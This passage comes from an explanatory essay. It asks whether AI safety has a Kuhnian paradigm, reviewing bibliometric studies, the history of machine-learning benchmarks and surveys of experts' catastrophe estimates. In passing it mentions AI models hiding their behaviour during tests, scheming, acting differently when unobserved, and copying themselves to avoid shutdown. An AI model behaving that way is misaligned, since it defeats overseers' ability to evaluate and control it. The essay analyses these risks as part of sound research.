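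Technologies do differ from theories in a way that matters for safety. Developers who adopt a bad design for AI will build badly designed AI, whereas physicists who adopt a false theory of light don't change how light behaves. Different designs can also coexist more easily than different theories, as cars and trains do, because their engineers rely on the same physics.

Eric Drexler's proposal for comprehensive AI services shows how people argue about designs. Drexler suggested that advanced AI could be many systems that each perform a limited service, instead of one agent that pursues its own goals. Some critics said the collection would turn into something like an agent anyway. Others said that people could not control it without first solving the alignment problem for agents, or that cheaper or more capable agents would drive it off the market. Someone could accept that Drexler's design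 is safe and still reject it because nobody would buy it, which would not be a good reason to reject a theory in physics.

### When outside goals can steer a science

AI safety's goal of avoiding harm came from outside the field. In the 1970s, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, at a research institute in Starnberg, Germany, asked when such a goal can successfully direct a science. Their answer, the finalization thesis (from the Latin *finis*, an end or purpose), was that a discipline becomes open to this kind of direction once its basic theory is mature. People outside the discipline can then influence which theories researchers develop next, as well as how others apply existing theories. Fluid mechanics is a plausible example. Physicists had its basic equations by the middle of the nineteenth century, and practical problems such as the flow of air over a wing later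 guided much of the new theory.

Before a discipline reaches that point, an outside goal can attract money and people, but researchers have to rely heavily on trial and error. AI safety seems to be in this position, because nobody has a mature theory of what neural networks learn or how they will behave in new situations. The thesis would therefore support the approach of groups like Dovetail, who want to understand agents before anyone tries to engineer safe ones.

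Finalization offers the same answer as Kuhn on whether the field is mature, since its supporters based their stages partly on his. It adds a doubtful claim about the right order of work. Critics argued that the Starnberg group never established that sciences have completed theories in the sense it needed. Thermometer makers had a practical aim and no mature theory of heat, yet their instruments helped to produce one. If AI safety researchers had to wait for a completed theory of intelligence, they would also be relying on developers to wait.

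### When decisions cannot wait

In the early 1990s, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced the term "post-normal science", a deliberate reference to Kuhn, for cases in which facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. They had environmental problems such as climate change in mind.

Funtowicz and Ravetz sorted problems by how uncertain the system is and how much depends on the decision. If both are low, the ordinary puzzle-solving of applied science is enough. If either is moderate, people need professional judgment, like that of a surgeon deciding how to treat a particular patient. If either is very high, Funtowicz and Ravetz thought experts should not be the only judges of the evidence. They proposed an "extended peer community" that includes the people the decision affects, who may know things the experts have missed and may question assumptions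 the experts share.

Parts of AI safety fall into each class. Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark is applied science. Whether to release a particular model after ambiguous tests is a matter of professional judgment, and whether to let companies build superintelligence at all looks like post-normal science.

Not everyone would agree that the problem is post-normal. Narayanan and Kapoor, who class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, would dispute both the stakes and the urgency. The category can't settle the argument about risk, because a person has to take a side in that argument before deciding that the problem is post-normal.

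Funtowicz and Ravetz would agree with those who say that AI safety as a whole is not a normal science, but they would disagree about what follows, because they saw no reason to expect a paradigm to arrive before people have to decide. The wider group of reviewers they recommend might notice that a company's safety case ignores some of the people its product could hurt, but would be no better than the company's own staff at telling whether a model had concealed its behaviour during a test. How governments should use experts' estimates in the meantime is a separate problem.

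### Why checking still matters

A defender of Kuhn can concede that AI safety may never go through his stages, that its problem may have no solution, and that several programmes may be healthier than one. It would still be worth knowing whether researchers can check one another's work. Two of Kuhn's tests help answer that question, whether they share exemplars and whether they share standards for what counts as a solution.

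People who build things need shared standards at least as much as people who make discoveries. An engineer can check another firm's plans for a bridge because both firms calculate loads the same way and agree on what counts as a failure. They don't need to share an interest in explaining the world. If AI safety researchers lack common standards, a developer who asks two of them to review the same system may get incompatible answers and have no way to choose between them.

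Kuhn gives an example of a measurement that physicists could not interpret without a theory. When they fired electrons at matter, they recorded peaks in how the electrons scattered, which at first had no apparent significance. The peaks became measurements of an electron's wavelength only after physicists connected them with a theory that predicted wave-like behaviour in moving matter. Even then, the experimenters had to redesign the apparatus before they could match the results to the theory unequivocally. A model's score on a deception benchmark may also lack a theory to interpret it. Misreading the score could do more harm than publishing a mistake in physics, because a developer might release a dangerous system as a result.

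Lakatos's alternative also depends on shared standards. Researchers in rival programmes can compete to predict a novel fact only if they agree on when it has occurred. *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about what high benchmark scores would show, so supporters of each can count the same scores as a successful prediction.

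## What the evidence shows on each of Kuhn's criteria

People who argue about whether AI safety has a paradigm mostly rely on their own experience of the field. Sociologists have looked for measurable signs of a paradigm. In 1970 Derek de Solla Price measured how quickly researchers in each discipline stop citing older papers, and his scores matched the usual ranking of disciplines from hard to soft. Later work showed that he had mainly measured how fast each literature was growing. Others compared the lengths of doctoral dissertations, because students can write shorter ones when their readers already accept the fundamentals.

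### Counting words

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, used word counts to measure how paradigmatic a discipline is. They expected researchers who share a paradigm to reuse the same few terms, and rival schools to use different ones. Their data were the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles, a 5 percent random sample of those published in eight disciplines from 1991 to 2011. They divided the articles into seven three-year periods.

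Their first measure, consensus, depends on how unevenly a discipline uses its vocabulary:

consensus = 1 − *H* / log *V*, where *H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the share of the text that consists of the word *w*, and *V* is the number of different words. Suppose a discipline has only four words. If its members use all four equally often, the score is 0. If one word makes up 70 percent of the text and the others 10 percent each, the score is about 0.32.

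The other two measures compare each period with the one before. Rapid discovery is high when few words from one period appear in the next. If each period has 10,000 distinct words and 6,000 appear in both, the score is 0.4. Stability gives more weight to words that researchers use often, so it is high when the most common terms stay the same. Evans and colleagues expected a discipline with a paradigm to score high on both, because its members try out many new ideas but keep the same central ones.

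The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. Physics had the highest stability, followed by chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. The order for rapid discovery was less familiar, with chemistry first and economics and psychology below sociology and political science.

The amount of text may have affected these scores. In the last period, the physics sample was about 17 times as long as the sociology sample. Longer texts contain many more rare words, which makes their vocabulary look more uneven, and chance differences between periods tend to average out in them. But length can't fully explain the scores, since economics had higher stability than biology despite having less text.

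The formulas work on any text, including forum posts, so researchers could apply them to AI safety if they used samples of equal length. They would still face the problem that made Price's index fail, which is that a fast-growing field keeps adding words, such as new model names, even when it makes no discoveries.

Word counts also can't show whether two people mean the same thing by "alignment". Evans and colleagues reply that a word's different meanings usually appear near different words, and they got similar results when they counted two-word phrases. Looking at nearby words works well for "culture", which biologists use near "petri" and sociologists don't. But it could miss the disagreement that matters most here, where two alignment researchers describe the same experiment in the same terms and disagree about what it was for.

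### Who works with whom

Another way to look for rival schools is to see who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) did this for safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to which list its keywords came from. Safety and ethics each made up about 45 percent, and under 10 percent were mixed.

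Their main result is that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. If two camps were equal in size and their members chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

The 83.1 percent probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by their papers and used the same papers to define the ties between authors. Writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors towards the safety label, so some of the match between them is automatic. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this automatic match, so the comparison can't correct for it.

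Roytburg and Miller also say the figure covers people who work exclusively on one side. That can't be right, because someone who has written only safety papers can't have shared a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. 51 percent of these authors had a mixed record, and the published percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller sorted the mixed authors into the two camps as well. The threshold for "mixed" was low, though, since one keyword from the other list was enough.

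Some of their other results are weaker than they look. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 86.4 percent with shuffled labels, so it is weak evidence that the connection between the camps is fragile. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent under shuffled labels, but the figure for ethics–ethics pairs was only 15.0 percent. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

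The study is decent evidence of two partly separate communities, but weaker evidence of two paradigms, because people who work on different topics tend to have different co-authors even when they share a paradigm. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where agent foundations researchers publish much of their work, so it provides little evidence about their dispute with prosaic alignment researchers.

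### What published safety research looks like

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked at the methods researchers use. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then added papers connected by citation to eleven influential ones. This gave them nearly 2,800 candidates, of which they kept 383 after reading.

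Mapping which terms occurred together revealed four clusters. One covered broad concerns about people and society, such as trust and accountability. Another covered reinforcement learning under safety constraints, where researchers try to keep an agent from doing damage while it learns. A third covered the reliability of programs that classify things, and the last covered deliberate attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

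Most of the work in the last three clusters resembles normal science. In reinforcement learning, for example, researchers often use a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping some cost below a limit. They can state a problem in these terms, then prove or test whether a method solves it. They inherited many of their tools from control theory and machine learning, so this part of AI safety may have matured as biochemistry did.

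The papers had less in common as a group. Of the eight concerns, the most frequent was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, and the least frequent was undesirable behaviour, which included theoretical work on superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that theoretical papers mostly proposed general frameworks, while applied papers tested particular algorithms that often lacked proven guarantees. Only about a tenth of the papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs.

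The review of 383 papers concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and should welcome many approaches. But this conclusion partly reflects the search terms. Someone who makes an image classifier robust to bad labels may never have read anything about alignment, so the papers may not come from a single community. The review also stops in 2023, includes few preprints and leaves out forums, so it underrepresents the people who argue most about paradigms.

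The two studies draw the field's boundaries differently. Roytburg and Miller put data privacy on the ethics side, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include privacy violations among the risks that AI safety research addresses, so the two studies could place the same researcher in different communities.

### Checking one another's results

Kuhn's second test is whether researchers can recognise a solution, and independent checks are one sign that they can. Navaie's July 2026 pilot found no independent checks in ten alignment papers. Four of the papers were about RLHF, three about safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness.

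Navaie looked for five practices in the ten papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for transparency, and one for complete reporting. The fifth practice, independent verification, could be a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study.

None of the ten papers had independent verification, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to 27.8 percent for the share of papers that have it. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²). Here *n* = 10 and *z* = 1.96, so the limit is 3.84 / 13.84. Navaie takes this to mean that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for possible mistakes by the single coder. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way.

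The test may also be unfair to new work. A paper that reports a discovery can seldom cite a replication of it, because other researchers have to read the paper first, so physics papers might also score close to zero. A better test would count how many other groups tried to reproduce each paper's result in the several years after publication, for both alignment papers and papers from an established science. Without that comparison, the pilot shows that these papers lacked outside checks, but not that alignment differs from other fields in this respect.

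### How machine learning converged

In 2011 Daniel Burfoot called AI a field without a paradigm. Within two years AI researchers were rapidly moving to a single method. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) explains how this happened, using 45 interviews, archives and data on about 90,000 papers.

AI's early leaders disagreed about what intelligence was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated the way people solve problems, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many limited modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. They demonstrated their programs on small problems, such as chess positions with few possible moves. These successes rarely carried over to harder problems, so nobody could show that a rival was wrong.

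For decades DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave leading researchers large grants with few conditions. One participant interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language research, recalled that the performance metric then was "Oh my God it does that?"

DARPA changed its approach when enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, wanted to see what the money was producing. He proposed a contest in which every team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

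The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A team at Carnegie Mellon University used rules written by people, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to work out the most probable words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when DARPA invited five more teams.

Researchers knew that counting correct words was crude, because it ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning. But it let them compare two programs without first agreeing on a theory of language. The practice spread to other problems, and researchers began to keep public leaderboards of the best scores. Koch and Peterson compare small improvements on a leaderboard to Kuhn's normal science, while a large jump meant that somebody had found something important.

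For about 25 years, machine learning researchers shared this standard but not a method. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all did reasonably well and went in and out of fashion. Researchers developed some unifying theories, such as those about how many examples a program needs to learn reliably, but these were about learning from data and did not settle what intelligence is.

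The shared method came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet was entered in a contest to identify objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was almost the same as a 1989 network's, but its builders trained it on graphics chips, which let them increase the number of parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there had been "a lot of stigma" around deep learning, and people began to change their minds only after striking results on a benchmark they understood.

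AlexNet won over machine learning researchers who had preferred other approaches, and it left them plenty to do, since they could try larger networks and more data. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar had roughly the same effect on the study of electricity. Publications on deep learning rose steeply from 2013, while those on rival methods stayed flat.

In AI, however, researchers had their standards for 25 years before they had AlexNet. A field can therefore agree on how to judge solutions before it finds its exemplar. This makes proposals like Navaie's code of evidence more promising than Kuhn's example would suggest.

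According to Koch and Peterson, neural networks needed fast chips, large datasets and, later, money from companies such as Google, as well as benchmarks. We can't determine from one history how much each of these mattered. Koch and Peterson also think benchmarks made the field more conservative, because the safest way to get a publishable score was to make a small improvement to the leading method.

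### Whether safety benchmarks could do the same

Safety researchers already have many benchmarks, and some work much as DARPA's contest did. For example, Anthropic's AI agents competed on scores when they tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour. Roytburg and Miller want to use a shared benchmark to bring safety and ethics researchers together. It would require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and to treat different groups of people fairly.

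A contest can settle a dispute only if both sides accept the scoring before they know the result. Speech recognition met this condition because even people who disliked statistical models could not deny that a correct transcript was correct, and a program that did well on unseen recordings was doing the job its users wanted. This would be hard to reproduce in AI safety, where TsviBT and Wentworth would be unlikely to accept a score on a deception benchmark in the same way.

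Benchmarks also measure average performance better than they measure the risk of rare disasters. If a model passes all *n* independent tests, its developers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need the model to pass about three million tests without a failure. These estimates apply to real use only if the tests resemble the situations the model will meet and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

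Aircraft designers face a similar problem, since they aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and can't run test flights for that long. But they know a lot about how aircraft fail and have records of past failures. Navaie points out that alignment researchers have neither well-defined failure modes nor such records.

It also matters who sets the test. DARPA chose the task and the measure, and had no speech recogniser of its own to sell. In AI today, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build them and benefit when others adopt them. Outside organisations such as METR test models too, but no funder can make every school enter the same contest, as DARPA once could, and agent foundations researchers would have little to submit.

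Researchers who evaluate AI also have different aims and methods. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey, identifies six approaches, including benchmarking. Benchmark results can also be fragile. *Position* (2026), a critique of how machine learning researchers judge their work, notes that the best-scoring method often depends more on the choice of test set than on the methods themselves.

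If safety researchers united around a benchmark, they might end up pursuing fewer approaches, as happened in machine learning. That loss of variety was tolerable in speech recognition because users soon noticed when a program got words wrong. In AI safety, researchers could drop an approach that scored badly and discover only after a much more capable system failed that they had needed it. Benchmarks are therefore more likely to unite people who work on particular measurable failures than to settle how to make such a system safe.

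### The five tests applied

The table applies the five tests to AI research, AI safety and interpretability. Each entry gives a verdict, how confident one can be in it, and the main evidence.

| Test | AI research | AI safety | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exemplars | Yes (high confidence). Researchers took AlexNet as a model and built larger networks. | Only within schools (medium). InstructGPT, logical induction and *Gender Shades* each serve a different group. | Yes (medium). Researchers learned from early work on circuits, then from sparse dictionaries. |
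| Agreed puzzles and standards | Yes (high). Benchmark scores have decided between methods since 1987, though critics dispute what some of them measure. | Only in parts (medium). Some failures have clear scores, but schools disagree about whether improving them is progress. | Partly (medium). Researchers share a list of open problems but have no satisfactory definition of a feature. |
| Fundamentals taken for granted | Mostly (medium). Researchers can publish a better score without saying what intelligence is. | No (medium). Researchers still dispute what the field covers and what alignment requires. | Partly (low). Most assume that networks represent features, but they argue about what features are. |
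| Rival schools gone or marginal | Yes (high up to 2018, when the publication data end). Work on other methods stagnated after 2013. | No (medium). Roytburg and Miller found some separation, and agent foundations and prosaic researchers reject each other's measures of progress. | Unclear (low). Supporters of dictionaries, parameter decomposition and simpler practical methods disagree, but they share much of their training. |
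| Anomalies treated within the framework | Mostly (medium). Researchers have often dealt with weak results by using larger networks and more data. | It depends on the school (low). Prosaic researchers try to train faults away, while critics treat the same faults as signs that the approach is wrong. | Less than before (medium). Researchers corrected shrinkage without doubting the theory, but later anomalies led some to look for a new one. |

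The table best fits the view that AI safety has several competing paradigms. The field as a whole does not clearly pass any of the tests, but some of its schools have exemplars and can recognise solutions to their own problems. This is compatible with the more careful version of the view that AI safety has no paradigm yet, which is only that the field as a whole lacks a mature one.

The view that one paradigm dominates fits AI research, and probably the safety teams at large AI companies. Supporting it for AI safety as a whole would require figures on how many people work in each school, which none of these studies provides. Critics who think Kuhn's categories don't fit can point to machine learning, where shared standards came long before a shared exemplar. That is a good reason to doubt his sequence of stages, but his criteria still identify a real difference between AI research and AI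 safety.

The evidence is thinnest on interpretability, where it comes mostly from arguments among a few researchers. Navaie's pilot included only two interpretability papers. The three studies don't cover AI safety textbooks and courses, where Kuhn would have looked for exemplars, and they mostly leave out the forums where disputes about fundamentals take place.

The most useful study that hasn't been done is one in which researchers show members of each school the same recent results and ask which results solve a problem worth solving. If their answers mostly matched, AI safety would be closer to a shared paradigm than the table suggests. Surveys of experts' beliefs about risk can't replace this study, because two people can make the same forecast and still disagree about what counts as a solution.

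## How far expert risk estimates diverge and whether paradigms explain it

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that a particular harm will happen by a particular date. In public arguments, people often quote only a number, their "p(doom)", without specifying the harm or the date. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two of the most extreme estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it below 1 percent. Surveys are a better place to start, because two well-known people can't show how opinion is distributed.

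### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth and latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied.

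AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of three versions of the question at random. The general version, which has no deadline, had a median answer of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The versions are a check on wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One, for example, adds a limit of a hundred years. In 2023 all three had medians of 5 or 10 percent.

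The median answer to the general question has doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, but the mean has risen only about two points from its 2023 value, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives as 16.2 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in the distribution can double the median. Answers already ranged from 0 to 100 percent in 2023, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave an answer of at least 10 percent, depending on the question.

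The Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, argue in teams for months. One question was whether AI would drive humanity to extinction by 2100, which leaves out disempowerment. The AI experts' median estimate was 3 percent, the figure IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes for the tournament, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

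The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For this panel, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

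*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study by MIT researchers, used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In a Delphi study, experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. IDM reports that a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would count as a catastrophe.

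| Survey | Who answered, and when | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Persuasion Tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Medians 12% and 2.1% |
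| Expert panel | AI experts, May–June 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| MIT Delphi study | 272 experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, or one of the other harms above | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

Much of the variation in this table arises because the estimates are for different events. For example, the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, but for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, gave 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. Comparing the 62 percent with LeCun's figure would suggest a large disagreement where there might be none.

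The tournament's and the panel's questions about catastrophe are the most comparable because they use the same definition. AI experts gave 12 percent in the 2022 tournament and 2 or 10 percent in the 2026 panel. However, the two groups were made up of different people, and the tournament did not specify how fast AI would progress.

Some of the spread also reflects each expert's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divided the total variation in the panel's forecasts into differences between experts and the uncertainty that each expert expressed, and each accounted for roughly half. This split covers all the panel's questions, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophe. The experts differed widely on those questions too, even on mathematics, where nobody's values or fears are at stake. *Artificial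 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them thought it 81 percent likely that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter thought it only 30 percent likely.

### What a paradigm explanation predicts

Kuhn thought that people with different paradigms judge by different standards and see different things when they look at the same scene. If that explains the spread of risk estimates, a person's view on one question should be a good guide to their views on others. People with high estimates should also have read different literature from people with low ones. And evidence that both groups have seen should do little to bring their estimates together, because each group will fit it into its own framework.

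But other explanations make the same predictions. Beliefs can cluster because one follows from another. For example, anyone who thinks AI systems will have no goals of their own will naturally think they will be easy to turn off. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so differences in what people read may result from the disagreement. And people can fail to converge simply because they started far apart.

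A little arithmetic shows how stubborn a difference in starting points can be. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns something new should multiply the odds they gave before by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a sceptic gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance and a worried colleague gives it 20 percent. They then see evidence that both consider five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptic should move to about 0.5 percent and the colleague to about 56 percent. They agree about what the evidence means and neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55. To move from 0.1 percent to 20 percent, the sceptic would need evidence about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

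People with rival paradigms would disagree about the ratio itself. If a model schemes during a test, the worried colleague might see strong evidence of danger and the sceptic a bug. One could therefore tell the two explanations apart by asking both sides in advance how much a given observation would change their estimates, but not just by watching them fail to agree.

The spread of estimates should also depend on whether AI safety has several paradigms or none. Several paradigms should produce clusters of estimates, each around the figure its school considers reasonable, whereas without any paradigm estimates could fall anywhere. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 49 percent of answers were below 10 percent, 25 percent were from 10 up to 25, and 26 percent were higher. These bands give no sign of two camps with a gap in the middle, but they are too broad to rule out clusters.

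### Two clusters of belief

Field looked directly for bundles of beliefs by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field found two clusters, which correspond to seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People in the tool cluster tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the agent cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Views on how soon to build AGI correlated with these beliefs.

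This looks like the bundling of beliefs that a paradigm explanation predicts, but they are only loosely correlated. Field drew the belief map using the statements with the strongest correlations, and a correlation of 0.25 was enough to connect two of them. Some people must also have belonged partly to both clusters. Of the respondents, 43 percent agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth probably agreed with both.

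The clusters are also little help in understanding the schools of AI safety, because Field surveyed so few people who belong to one. Academic researchers made up 66.3 percent of the sample, people in industry 16.3 percent and safety researchers 9.3 percent. These percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, so eight would be safety researchers. That group's average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from only seven people, most of whom had been through the same fellowship in Cambridge. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. The difference is striking, but the group is too small and too similar in background to represent the field.

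Field's findings on familiarity bear on the prediction about literature. The survey asked experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The paper's table shows that 21 percent knew the concept well or fairly well and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. The abstract is therefore wrong to say that only 21 percent had heard of it. The share was at least 37 percent, and probably higher, since the 63 percent includes people who had heard the name. Even so, a concept many safety researchers consider basic is unfamiliar to most of the people who publish on machine learning.

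The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. That difference is bigger, but it could arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about oversight.

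An experiment within the survey could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern about AI rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant and didn't clearly depend on which text they had read. Field takes this as a sign that their worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued past the reading, so each text had about 22 readers, who spent five minutes or less on it. An experiment of that size would detect only a large effect, and such a short reading is unlikely to change many people's minds.

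### Opponents who studied each other's case

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, while the worried group mostly knew the field. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

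The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, which left the worried group's median more than 160 times higher. The Institute found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other, so differences in what they had read can't be the main reason they disagree. Such differences may still explain some of what Field found among people who had never studied the subject.

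Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. This is close to the test described earlier, because it makes both sides commit in advance. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own conditional forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5 percent, averaged across both possible answers.

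The two sides disagreed much more about the century than about the next few years. The sceptics expected change to be slow and thought people would have time to respond. Over the next thousand years, both groups saw a substantial chance of very bad outcomes. The sceptics' disagreement therefore seems to be more about timing than about whether the idea of dangerous AI makes sense. But timing can't explain all of the 160-fold gap between the two sides' estimates for 2100. On the Institute's 2026 panel, assuming rapid rather than slow progress raised the median expert's estimate for 2100 only five-fold. The comparison is rough, because that panel had different members and a somewhat different definition of disaster.

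The Institute concluded that most of the disagreement came from deeper differences in the participants' worldviews. Competing paradigms would explain that finding, but so would different priors in the two groups about how often unprecedented disasters happen. Superforecasters earn their reputation partly by assuming that things will mostly go on as they have, and someone who starts from that assumption will give a low estimate of AI risk without belonging to any school of AI safety.

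In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026; first released December 2025) tried to find the source of such disagreements without bringing anyone together, by using several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compare opposing arguments and look for root divergences, disagreements that would remain even if the others were resolved.

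LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what current systems can do and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and thinks these assistants will block the attempts much as a spam filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

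Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the interviews. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts and rarely about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about whether AI companions are good for people. The optimists and pessimists also reached incompatible conclusions more often on existential risk than on other subjects, in 82.0 percent of the pairs compared, against 36.9 percent for employment.

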